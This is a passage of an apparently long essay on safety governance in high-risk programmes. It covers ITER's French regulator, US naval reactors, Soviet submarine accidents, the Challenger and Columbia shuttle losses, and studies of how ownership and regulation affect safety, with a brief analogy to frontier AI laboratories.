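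In 2024 ITER presented a new plan that changed the vessel's lining from beryllium to tungsten. ITER also proposed to make the safety case in stages, using what it learned in each phase of operation to justify the next. It could not yet make a convincing case for the reactor's whole life, because some of the data would come only from running the reactor. ASN thought the staged approach suitable for an experiment, but warned that ITER might finish one stage and then be unable to show that the next was safe.

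### Suspected fraud in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 ASN merged with its technical institute and became ASNR. On 24 November that year ITER told ASNR that it suspected fraud by a contractor making supports that ITER classed as important for safety. The contractor appeared not to have met a requirement that the paint be easy to clean of radioactive contamination. ASNR's *Lettre de suite de l'inspection du 3 décembre 2025* (2025) records that by the time inspectors visited on 3 December, work on the supports had stopped and ITER's first findings seemed to confirm the fraud.

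In January 2026 ITER reported another case, a lifting plan that appeared to be forged, found during a check of lifting work on the site. The load was not important for safety, but the inspectors who came unannounced on 19 February wanted to know whether the same thing could happen with a load that was. ITER and the contractor had not finished their inquiries. ASNR's *Lettre de suite de l'inspection du 19 février 2026* (2026) also describes cooling-water system supports, classed as important for safety, that a manufacturer had apparently made from an out-of-date drawing.

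When ITER lowered the second sector into the pit in 2025, the sectors and the temporary column supporting them shifted, which nobody had anticipated. Engineers added bracing before they lowered the third sector, and this limited the movement. ASNR asked ITER to show that the shift had not affected the column's anchorage in the slab.

ASNR was still critical of ITER in its annual report for 2025. It said ITER had not finished reorganising its safety work, needed to improve its handling of deviations, and was not taking adequate account of the effects of its many design changes. ASNR was more positive after an unannounced inspection on 30 July 2026. In *Lettre de suite de l'inspection du 30 juillet 2026* (2026), it called the work it had checked broadly satisfactory, though it found some deviation reports too muddled for anyone not directly involved to follow.

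### The pressure-equipment exemption

The vacuum vessel has two steel walls with water between them. Since 2009 ITER had classed it as nuclear pressure equipment, a category designed for vessels that are mainly at risk of bursting from the pressure of the fluid inside. In March 2025 ITER asked to remove the vessel from this category. It argued that the walls would have to be just as thick without the water, because magnetic forces determine their thickness (Martinez, 2025, *Exclusion de la Chambre à Vide d'ITER*). If the hot gas drifts up or down and its electric current collapses, currents flow through the vessel and the magnetic field pushes hard on the walls.

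ITER supported this with a ratio. It calculated the greatest deformation of the steel in the worst magnetic event, and the greatest deformation from water at 18 bar. Water reaches this pressure only when operators heat the vessel to drive out impurities. The rules permit slightly more deformation in a rare event, so ITER divided by an allowance of 1.111:

ratio = 0.02533 / (1.111 × 0.005145) ≈ 4.43

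At the normal working pressure of 11 bar, the ratio was almost 15.

ASNR's technical experts questioned this argument in *Avis d'expertise n° 2025-00128* (2025) because ITER had chosen a very unlikely event, although its own guide to exemptions called for a comparison with normal operation. With a more ordinary event, the ratio fell to 2.7. When the experts compared stresses in the steel instead of deformations, the magnetic load was only about 2 to 2.5 times the pressure load.

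ASNR granted the exemption on 14 April 2026. To qualify, ITER had to show that pressure was not a significant factor in the design. In *Décision nº 2026-DC-042* (2026), ASNR's commissioners called the pressure forces small compared with the magnetic ones, which is generous given that they can be up to half as large.

But they attached conditions. An accredited outside body must check the manufacture, installation and repair of the vessel parts that matter for safety. ITER must set a limit on the size of flaws in the welds between sectors, strict enough to prevent a sudden rupture. It also has 12 months to list its safety requirements for the vessel, and must include them in its file for the assembly hold point, which the exemption did not release.

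### Weak culture or unsuitable rules

Supporters of the exemption say it shows that France was regulating a fusion machine with rules written for fission. Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026) traces the old classification to water-cooled fission reactors, where pressure is the main load. Britain regulates fusion machines like other uses of radioactive material outside the nuclear industry, and the American regulator has proposed new rules. The complaint about the vessel is reasonable, but Martinez acknowledges that ITER itself proposed the classification in 2009, probably because an existing set of rules was convenient.

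The pressure rules also had little to do with the 2022 refusal. Under any sensible rules for a fusion reactor, a regulator would want to know whether the sectors fitted together, whether the slab could bear the weight and whether the shielding protected workers. Unsuitable rules cannot explain forged certificates, or why ITER took more than a year and a half to tell manufacturers how to avoid a known fault.

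The evidence that the regulator improved ITER's safety culture is mixed. In 2021 the forged certificates came to light after an alert from ASN, but in 2025 and 2026 ITER reported both suspected frauds itself. This looks like progress, though some of the credit may belong to Pietro Barabaschi, who became director-general in 2022. ASNR was still criticising the handling of deviations four years after it first called the problem one of safety culture, which suggests that outside inspectors can require an organisation to analyse its mistakes without making its staff want to do so.

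The regulator did prevent the project from welding the sectors before ITER had dealt with their faults. It could do so because it did not answer to the ITER Council. The members wanted the reactor finished and could put pressure on the central managers, but they had no vote on the hold point. The Soviet Union had no comparable body in 1983, when physicists found the fault in the Chernobyl control rods.

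### How much time the hold point has cost

ITER was years late before the hold point existed. Its expected completion date had slipped from 2016 to 2020, and Madia's team blamed much of the delay on the Council's need for unanimity. In 2016 the Council moved the reactor's first operation to 2025. The current plan is to begin fusion experiments with deuterium in 2035.

| Cause of delay | What is known about its effect |
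|---|---|
| Slow decisions by the members | Madia's team called the effect on cost and schedule devastating |
| Faulty sectors and thermal shields | Repairs began after late 2022 and continued into 2025 |
| The pandemic and the war in Ukraine | Both contributed to the need for a new schedule, but nobody has published a separate figure |
| The assembly hold point | ITER reported no delay as of February 2022 |
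| Pressure-equipment rules | Barabaschi called the exemption very important for timely progress, but gave no figure |

The hold point has been in force for almost five years since ASN's refusal, but it has probably delayed ITER by far less than that. ITER could not have used permission well while it was repairing the sectors, and ASNR reported for 2025 that it was still waiting for a new application, which ITER planned to submit in 2026. The refusal may even have saved time, because if ITER had welded the first sectors before discovering the corrosion, it would have had to repair the shields inside a partly joined machine. But the second sector was months from being ready in early 2022, so ITER might have found the corrosion before welding anyway.

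The pressure-equipment rules are a more plausible example of delay caused by regulation. Barabaschi made them a priority soon after he took office, according to the ITER Organization's *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach*, and ASNR decided 13 months after ITER applied. But work on the vessel continued in the meantime.

By the end of November 2026, there was no public sign that ASNR had released the hold point. ITER had by then placed seven of the nine sectors in the pit, each with its thermal shield and two magnets, and was about six months ahead of its 2024 schedule. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reported that the last two should follow by the spring or the second quarter of 2027. The main task will then be to align and weld the sectors, and ITER may be waiting only for the regulator. ASNR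 would also find it harder to refuse than in 2022, when no sector was in the pit, because correcting a serious fault could now mean lifting finished sectors out.

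## Naval reactors and the Space Shuttle

Unlike ITER, the US Navy's reactor programme has no outside regulator that can stop its work, yet the Navy reports that the reactors in its submarines and aircraft carriers have never had an accident. Soviet submarine reactors had about ten accidents, and NASA lost two space shuttles and the fourteen people aboard them. Each programme belonged to a single government, so state ownership alone cannot explain why their safety records differ so much.

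### How Naval Reactors regulates itself

In 1948 the US Navy put Captain Hyman Rickover, later an admiral, in charge of a new nuclear power branch. By 1949 he had arranged to run the same work for the Atomic Energy Commission. He led the programme for more than 33 years, and his organisation, Naval Reactors, still belongs to both the Navy and the Department of Energy.

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) describes its responsibility as total. It designs the reactors, oversees their construction, sets the rules for running them and disposes of them afterwards. It is also responsible for radiation safety and for selecting and training the crews. The civilian nuclear regulator does not license its reactors.

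Rickover believed that responsibility had to rest with one identifiable person: "You may share it with others, but your portion is not diminished." Directors of Naval Reactors now serve at least eight years, so they will probably still be in charge when the results of their decisions appear. Admiral John Richardson was an exception, serving only from 2012 to 2015.

Rickover interviewed officer candidates himself, and he wanted operators to know why a procedure worked as well as how to follow it. At Chernobyl, by contrast, the operators had a rule about the control rods, but nobody had told them what it was for. Navy trainees now spend 24 weeks on theory and another 24 on a working reactor, then qualify again on their own ship. Officers must pass an examination set by headquarters, and future captains take a further course there.

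Naval Reactors headquarters hears about faults in several ways. Its representatives work inside the laboratories, the shipyards and the main contractors. Admiral Bill Houston (2025), the current director, told the Senate that he directly supervises the laboratories and related work at the shipyards. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), part of the official report on the second shuttle loss, says that Naval Reactors' leaders ask for bad news and minority opinions. If nobody disagrees with a proposal, managers have to examine it critically themselves.

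The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) reports that American ships have travelled more than 179 million miles on nuclear power. The reactor-year, one reactor in service for one year, is a better measure for safety. DVIDS's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*, a military news item from 2025, gives totals of 273 reactors and more than 7,700 reactor-years.

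If accidents happen at random at a steady rate of r per reactor-year, the chance of having none in that time is

P(no accidents) = e^(−7,700 × r)

This falls to 5 per cent when r is about one in 2,600. The Navy has about 100 reactors in service, so that rate would mean an accident roughly every 26 years. The record makes a higher rate unlikely, but it does not prove the risk is tiny.

The record is also the Navy's own, and outsiders cannot fully check it. A catalogue of ship reactor accidents by NKS, a Nordic nuclear safety research body, lists a possible American accident in 1954. The Navy's record also does not include the submarine *Thresher*, which sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe had probably burst and that the reactor had then shut down, leaving the crew without the power to surface. The sinking was not a nuclear accident, but the reactor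 shutdown probably contributed to it.

Even with these doubts, Naval Reactors is strong evidence that a programme can be safe without an outside regulator. Part of the explanation is that the fleet, which needs the ships at sea, does not set the reactor rules, so its commanders cannot relax them when they are in a hurry. The Navy also has its own reasons to fear an accident, because crews live close to the reactors and more than 50 foreign countries let the ships into their ports. But nobody outside Naval Reactors can overrule it if its engineers are wrong, so its safety depends heavily on who leads it.

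### Reactor accidents on Soviet submarines

On 4 July 1961, the cooling system of one of the Soviet submarine K-19's reactors sprang a leak in the North Atlantic. The Soviet Union had hurried the submarine into service to catch up with the Americans, and its builders had not fitted a back-up cooling system. Crew members went into the reactor compartment and improvised one. They prevented a worse accident, but eight of them died of radiation sickness within weeks.

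On 10 August 1985 another submarine, K-431, was refuelling at Chazhma Bay, near Vladivostok. According to 19FortyFive's *‘Blown Apart’*, workers lifted the reactor lid too far and set off a runaway chain reaction. The explosion killed ten people and scattered radioactive debris over ships, docks and the shore. The navy had good reason to know the danger, because the submarine K-11 had suffered a reactor accident during refuelling in 1965.

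Only four of the ten or so Soviet accidents happened at sea. Most of the others happened during construction, refuelling, repair or modification. Better-trained crews would therefore not have been enough, which makes Naval Reactors' direct supervision of American shipyards look especially valuable.

Secrecy made it harder to learn from these accidents. Most specialists knew little about the aftermath of the K-431 explosion for over 30 years. Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, asked the Russian government to declassify information about its submarine accidents (Bellona, 2003). In 2002 the navy's commander-in-chief replied that the navy was "unaware of any open sources" for such information. But a Russian court had already acquitted Alexander Nikitin, a former naval officer who wrote about the fleet for Bellona and spent 11 months in custody. His defence had shown that everything he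 compiled came from open sources.

Luck is unlikely to explain the difference between the two navies' accident records. Their nuclear fleets were of broadly similar size, so at the Soviet accident rate the Americans would have had about ten accidents on average, and the chance of having none would be about one in 22,000. Both navies mostly used water-cooled reactors, worked in secret and were racing each other. These conditions can make a programme more dangerous, but they did not determine either navy's safety record.

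### The evidence about Challenger's O-rings

Two solid-fuel boosters helped launch the Space Shuttle. Morton Thiokol built them under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint between them. At ignition, gas pressure was meant to push the first ring into the gap and seal it, with the second ring as a back-up. On 28 January 1986, a joint in *Challenger*'s right booster leaked hot gas, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

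The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) traced the fault to a 1977 test in which pressure opened the joint, though the designers had expected it to close the joint. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable", and his branch sent two memoranda repeating the warning, but NASA kept the design. In December 1982 NASA acknowledged that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened, so a leak past the first ring could destroy the shuttle. But managers kept citing the second ring as a reason to fly.

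Cold made the problem worse by stiffening the rubber, which then moved more slowly into a gap. The coldest launch before *Challenger*'s last flight was in January 1985, when the joints were at 53°F (12°C). Hot gas blew past the first ring in two of the joints between segments, and engineers later found blackened grease there.

Managers looked for a link between temperature and O-ring damage by comparing only the flights with damage. Those flights had taken place on both warm and cold days, so the managers saw no pattern. The commission included the flights without damage and found that joints between segments had suffered heat damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones would have been about one in 300. Nobody made this comparison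 before the launch, although NASA had all the data.

### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers heard that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight, and they set up a telephone conference with Marshall for that evening. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who specialised in the seals, explained that cold would delay the first ring from sealing until the second could no longer back it up. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.

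The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident took testimony from most of those involved. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch and that the shuttle might then have to wait until April. He also argued that gas had passed the O-rings on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify his concern.

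Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break, which lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. The senior manager, Jerald Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision without the engineers, and Thiokol came back on the line to recommend launching. Nobody spoke when Marshall asked whether anyone on the call disagreed.

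Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that its boosters were ready. That night, he found himself trying to prove that they would fail, and could not. Doubt about the seals therefore counted in favor of launching, when it should have delayed the launch.

The people with the power to stop the launch never heard about the argument. Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, called the shuttle programme's manager, Arnold Aldrich, just before midnight to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters. They did not mention the O-rings because they considered the matter settled at their level. The launch director testified that he would have waited for 53°F if he had known about the argument; the joint was at about 31°F when *Challenger* took off.

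The engineers and managers also disagreed about how dangerous the shuttle was overall. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. At the managers' rate, a shuttle could launch every day for 300 years with one expected loss. Feynman pointed out that about one in 25 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, and he thought a rate below one in 100 might be possible with great care.

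NASA eventually flew the shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, or about one per 68 flights. If management's estimate of the risk had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been less than one in a million.

### Normalisation of deviance

In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described the history of the decision to launch *Challenger* as a "normalisation of deviance". She meant that people gradually come to accept departures from their own standards because earlier departures did no harm. Each acceptance becomes a precedent for the next. On her account, NASA's managers mostly followed their procedures and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

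The O-ring record shows the process clearly. The designers had expected no hot gas to reach the rings at all.

| Date | What engineers found | How managers responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had burned 1.3 mm into a ring | They did not report it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Gas had damaged rings in two joints | They accepted burns of up to 2.3 mm, because a ring had sealed in a test with 2.4 mm missing |
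| January 1985 | Gas had passed several first rings on the coldest flight | They called the risk acceptable, and the summary for top managers left out temperature |
| April 1985 | A burn of 4.3 mm, when a model had predicted at most 1.8 mm | They imposed a formal bar on launching, then waived it for six flights in a row |
| December 1985 | Damage was continuing | Thiokol asked to close the problem, and NASA's tracking system listed it as closed five days before the accident |

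Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request to close the problem, told the commission that he had done so "because I was asked to do it". Mulloy said the entry in the tracking system was a mistake.

Managers sometimes described the remaining rubber as a safety factor. When gas had burned a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed, they claimed a factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because the designers did not expect the beam to crack.

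A precautionary test of the O-rings probably increased the damage. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the rings to check that they sealed, and NASA raised the pressure to make the test more reliable. The air seems to have blown holes in the protective putty, which let jets of hot gas reach the rings. One of the first nine missions had trouble in the joints between segments, compared with more than half of the missions after NASA adopted the highest pressure.

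Vaughan's explanation fits the years of reviews better than the night before the launch. By then Boisjoly and his colleagues had recognised the deviance and said so, and managers overruled them. The process is also easier to identify after an accident, because every complicated programme accepts some faults that turn out to be harmless. The O-ring case stands out because NASA repeatedly raised its limits without understanding the cause of the damage.

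### The foam strike on Columbia

Seventeen years later, NASA made a similar mistake. Insulating foam had fallen from the shuttle's fuel tank on many flights and hit the spacecraft, although the design did not allow for such impacts. NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece came off near the front of the tank, and NASA flew the next mission without a convincing explanation. On 16 January 2003 foam from the same area struck *Columbia*'s left wing 82 seconds after launch.

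AIChE's *Self evaluation tool* notes that engineers raised serious concerns within a day. They asked three times for the military to photograph the wing in orbit. Managers cancelled one request after the military began acting on it, and the other two produced no photographs. The managers saw no threat to the flight and thought they could not repair the wing anyway. Investigators later concluded that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but might have worked, so photographs could have helped save the crew.

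Without pictures, engineers estimated the damage with a computer model. By one estimate, the piece of foam was 640 times larger than the pieces in the data behind the model, but this warning appeared at the bottom of a crowded slide. The full briefing took 40 minutes, and the mission's managers got a three-minute version. E-mails in which engineers shared their worries with each other never reached these managers. On 1 February, as *Columbia* returned through the atmosphere, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven.

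The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) rejected NASA's claim to investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. After *Challenger*, NASA had created a safety office at headquarters but had not given it direct authority over safety staff elsewhere, who were still funded by the programmes they checked. Government auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990, as did a review team in 1999. In 2002 another group proposed giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" needed for a launch. That body would have had real authority to stop a launch, but NASA had not created it when *Columbia* took off.

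NASA was also under pressure to save money and keep to a schedule. The shuttle budget had lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power in a decade, and managers needed the shuttle to deliver parts of the International Space Station on time. The end of the space race had removed the pressure of a rival that might overtake NASA, but it had also made money harder to get.

### What the Columbia board learned from the Navy

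The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with Naval Reactors and with SUBSAFE, the Navy's programme for preventing submarines from flooding. The Navy started SUBSAFE two months after losing *Thresher* in 1963 and limited how deep each submarine could dive until separate inspectors had certified it. In 1968 the Navy lost *Scorpion*, which had not completed certification, but it has lost no nuclear submarine at sea since.

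The board found it especially important that in both Navy programmes, the engineers who set technical requirements and decide on exceptions do not manage the budget or the schedule, whereas NASA's shuttle programme controlled all four. A shuttle programme manager could keep a launch on time by granting an exception, and might have to explain the delay after refusing one.

Naval Reactors had also learned more systematically from the *Challenger* accident than NASA had. Since 1996 it had taught the accident's lessons to more than 5,000 of its people. NASA had no comparable training based on its own accidents, though some of its senior managers had recently attended the Navy's course.

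The board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority could grant exceptions to technical standards. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Such a body might have prevented both accidents. Mulloy, who managed the booster project, could not have waived the launch constraint six times, and the shuttle programme could not have decided for itself that falling foam was routine.

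The technical authority would still have belonged to NASA under this recommendation, so the board was not quite proposing an outside regulator. It did not want safety to become the concern of a separate office that watched the engineers. The board noted that in Naval Reactors, the engineers who own the technical requirements are also responsible for safety.

### Whether the comparison is fair to NASA

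A space shuttle is much harder to make safe than a mature reactor. Feynman described its main engines as at or beyond the edge of engineering experience, and a crew could do little if a booster failed during launch. Naval reactors are fairly simple and inherently stable, and they can cope with many changes without immediate action by the operators. By 2003 they had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years, while the shuttles had spent about three years in orbit, so the Navy had far more experience to learn from. Some theorists argue that accidents are inevitable in any technology as complicated as the shuttle, however good the organisation. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought this view was useful as a warning, but it did not want NASA to accept preventable risks because of it.

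The objection applies less to the decisions that led to the losses of Challenger and Columbia. NASA could have waited for a warmer day or asked for photographs without any new technology. The Navy also chose some of its advantages. It tried a reactor cooled by liquid metal in its second nuclear submarine, then settled on water because experience showed it was more suitable. NASA gave Thiokol the booster contract mainly because of its low cost, although Thiokol's proposal had ranked last of four for design and development. And the Soviet accidents show that a navy could have a poor safety record even with water-cooled reactors.

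Even an excellent organisation might have lost a shuttle, since the engineers estimated the risk at one in 100 flights. The 22 successful missions after *Columbia* cannot show that NASA's reforms worked, because even at the earlier rate of loss there was about a two in three chance that all of them would succeed. Frontier AI is closer to the shuttle than to a naval reactor, because its developers keep changing the technology and do not fully understand it. An internationally owned AI laboratory could copy the Navy's division of authority, but it could not expect the same safety record from that alone.

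## What separates the careful programmes from the careless ones

The cases differ in almost every respect that might explain how carefully people worked. The answers to the six questions are, in brief:

| Case | Pressure to proceed | Who raised the danger | Who reviewed it | Who could stop the work | What stayed secret | Response to earlier warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the atmosphere | War | A senior physicist | Project colleagues | Project leaders | The whole question | No earlier event to learn from |
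| Criticality deaths, fallout, Castle Bravo | War, then an arms race | Project scientists and doctors | Programme staff | Programme leaders | Health risks, from residents | Weak until people had died |
| Soviet power reactors | Demand for electricity | The reactor's own scientists and designers | State bodies tied to the industry | Nobody independent | Known faults, from operators | Reported, then neglected |
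| CERN's collisions | A costly machine awaiting use | Physicists and outside critics | CERN theorists, then CERN's advisers | CERN and its member governments | Very little | No earlier accident |
| CERN's magnets | A start date | Nobody, for the faulty joint | CERN staff and a French institute | CERN | Very little | Staff noticed a faint sign too late |
| ITER | Years of delay | Inspectors and some staff | The French regulator | The French regulator | A critical management report | Slow analysis of known faults |
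| US naval reactors | An arms race | Engineers, at headquarters' request | Naval Reactors | Naval Reactors | Much of the technical record | Regular teaching about past accidents |
| Space Shuttle | Schedule and budget | Engineers | The shuttle programme and its contractors | Senior managers, whom the warnings did not reach | Little | Wider limits on acceptable damage |

No single factor separates the careful programmes from the careless ones. Los Alamos was both careful and careless. Its physicists studied for years whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, but they let a colleague use a screwdriver to hold a reflector over plutonium.

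### Ownership by one state or several

The US and Soviet navies are the best test of how state ownership affects safety, because each belonged to a single state but their accident records differ greatly. Ownership by one state therefore does not determine how safe a programme will be, although it could still make accidents somewhat more or less likely.

International membership alone did not prevent mistakes. CERN had 20 member states when its engineers fitted relief valves sized for a tenth of the helium that later escaped. ITER has seven members, yet someone forged welders' certificates. France's national regulator, applying French law, stopped ITER from welding misshapen sectors together. Shared ownership helped only indirectly, through the treaty in which the members had agreed that the project must obey that law.

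### Larger samples of public and private owners

American environmental law applies the same rules to public and private owners, so researchers can compare thousands of them. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) examined 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities serving at least 10,000 people under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11 per cent of the power plants, 18 per cent of the hospitals and 89 per cent of the utilities. They controlled for differences between states and years, earlier violations, local poverty and unemployment, and some features of each facility, such as whether it was a major source of pollution.

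| Outcome | Publicly owned compared with private | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean-air rules in a given year | 1 percentage point more likely, or 9% relative to the average | Yes |
| Being a high-priority violator of clean-air rules | 1 percentage point more likely, or 20% relative to the average | Yes |
| Health violations by water utilities | 0.02 more a year, or 14% relative to the average | Yes |
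| Monitoring and reporting violations by water utilities | 0.18 more a year, or 29% relative to the average | Yes |
| Any punishment for breaking clean-air rules | About 1% less likely | No |
| A fine for breaking clean-air rules | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action against a water utility | 3% less likely | No |

Konisky and Teodoro attribute the pattern to politics. A company can often pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to pay for it. Fining a public agency also takes money from the public that the regulator is supposed to protect, and no environmental regulator could credibly threaten to close the US Navy. A public agency may also have powerful allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court decisions over its Tellico Dam and then obtained an exemption through legislation.

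The differences in compliance are small in absolute terms, and ownership was not assigned at random. Public hospitals may serve poorer people, and public utilities may serve places that companies avoid. Local averages capture these differences only roughly. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large facility covered by the clean-air data, the gap in compliance was no longer statistically significant. They argue that even the insignificant gaps in punishment are informative because their data cover nearly every facility. That is a fair defence of the figures as a description of those years, but a weaker one for predicting how regulators will treat some other public body.

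A sale is a better test, because the pipes and customers stay much the same while the owner changes. Sorensen Montoya (2024), in *Privatization and Quality*, followed municipal water systems that private companies bought in four states, and compared them with similar systems that stayed public. Privatisation led to about 1.4 fewer violations and a 20 per cent fall in an index of regulated contaminants. The sample average was 1.17 violations, so the privatised systems would presumably have had more violations than average without the sale.

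Konisky and Teodoro's result for monitoring is less secure. *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership* (2020), which used more than 2 million violation records, also found that public water systems broke more health rules, but found that private ones broke more monitoring rules. Some private systems missed a required sample and never submitted it. A company might skip a cheap test to avoid discovering an expensive problem, in which case official counts would understate health violations by the owners who test least.

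From the late 1990s, about half of US nuclear reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity at market prices. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change at reactors that kept their old owners. She measured safety by unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation doses, and found that it improved after the sales. Other researchers had found that the same sales raised electricity generation by 10 percentage points, so the improvement did not come from producing less electricity.

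Hausman thinks the new owners had more to lose from a shutdown, because they lost profit every day a plant was offline. She stresses that this incentive depends on a regulator strong enough to shut an unsafe plant. She also acknowledges that her estimates are noisy because unsafe events are rare, and that none of her measures directly captures the risk of a catastrophe. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems with the data and methods in this research and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. That effect was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. The sales probably didn't harm routine safety, but the evidence that they improved it is weak.

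Hausman's study is also poor evidence about governments, because it compares owners under different pricing rules rather than states with companies. Even among private owners, safety can depend on the type of company. Gilje and Wittry (2022), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that American coal mines became less safe for workers under publicly listed companies, mostly at the mines where productivity rose fastest.

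Together, these studies suggest that public owners in the United States break routine health and environmental rules slightly more often than private ones, and that regulators may treat them more leniently. The studies provide much less evidence about disasters, which are too rare for any of them to count.

### Rivals and secrets

Competition cannot fully explain carelessness. Naval Reactors kept its standards through an arms race, whereas NASA lost *Columbia* after the space race ended, and Slotin's fatal accident happened in peacetime. Steinberg even blamed the arrogance of the Soviet weapons ministry partly on its lack of competitors.

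Every programme was under some pressure to proceed, but they differed in whether that pressure reached the people who made decisions about safety. Fleet commanders could not relax the Navy's reactor rules, but a request from the electricity controller in Kiev was enough to postpone the test at Chernobyl.

The Navy is also the strongest counterexample to the idea that secrecy makes a programme unsafe. Its reactor programme is highly secret, while NASA lost Challenger despite launching the shuttle in public and having all the O-ring data it needed. Secrecy did the clearest harm when it kept people from learning about a hazard they were exposed to. The Soviet ministry hid the cause of the Leningrad accident from other plants, and American officials never told the Ratliffs about the risk from fallout. The Navy, by contrast, explains its procedures to its operators.

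### Regulators and early warnings

Naval Reactors shows that a programme can have a good record without an outside regulator, and ITER shows that a regulator with the power to stop work does not guarantee a good safety culture. But ITER's regulator did prevent an irreversible step while known faults remained. The Navy has a similar check internally, because the engineers who grant exceptions to technical rules do not manage the budget or the schedule. The Soviet reactor programme had no engineers in that position, and NASA did not yet have them when it lost either shuttle.

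CERN ran the collider at half energy after the magnet accident, although no outside body could force it to. Outside control therefore can't fully explain why some programmes are careful. A programme may need less of it when, like CERN, it has to give up little to be cautious.

American nuclear power offers some evidence from a larger number of plants. Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress then gave regulation to a new agency, partly because the Commission had lost credibility at public hearings, where critics accused it of suppressing its own engineers' doubts about emergency cooling. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, studied how long reactors waited for an operating licence and how they performed afterwards. After allowing for the reactor's age and technical features, a review that took 1 per cent longer was associated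 with about 0.4 per cent fewer reported safety incidents a month. If that relationship held over larger changes, doubling the review time would be associated with about 24 per cent fewer incidents.

Benson does not claim to have proved that longer reviews caused the improvement. The incidents were also minor, and minor incidents may be a poor guide to the risk of a meltdown. Still, the result suggests that the extra scrutiny was more than paperwork.

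A regulator's staff matter too, though perhaps only a little. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that less experienced inspectors tended to go to American nuclear plants far from the regulator's offices. Doubling inspectors' experience raised plant staff's emergency training scores by 0.3 percentage points. In France, Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring of nuclear stations made managers follow the reporting rules more closely but did not change how much care they took. Similarly, ITER's reporting has improved more than its handling of faults.

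Paying attention to precursor events doesn't guarantee safety either. The warnings about NASA's O-rings and the Soviet control rods reached people who could have changed the design but accepted the risk or put off the repair. Good habits also could have done little about a warning as faint as the temperature rise before CERN's magnet accident.

Responding to a warning usually means giving something up. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* examined American mines after a disaster at another mine in the same state. In the second year, accident rates fell by between 18 and 80 per cent, while productivity fell by 11 per cent. Mine managers evidently could work more safely but had not thought it worth the lost output until a disaster occurred nearby. Distance makes a warning easier to dismiss. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents,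 and Anomalies* notes that people in other countries commonly respond to a nuclear accident by saying they do not build their reactors that way.

The explanation that best fits the evidence is therefore narrower than any of the original six. Programmes did better when someone who was not responsible for output had the power to refuse the next step and knew enough about the hazard to use it. CERN's decision to halve its energy is an exception, and six or seven programmes are too few to rule out others.

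### Normal accidents and high reliability

Researchers have long disagreed about whether any organisation can make some technologies safe. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He focused on two properties of systems. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if one failure leads to another too fast for people to intervene.

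Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, however good its staff are. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his verdict on Three Mile Island: "The system caused the accident, not the operators." Back-ups may not help, because they make the system more complicated and encourage people to take more risks. The political scientist Scott Sagan developed the argument by collecting near-misses with American nuclear weapons.

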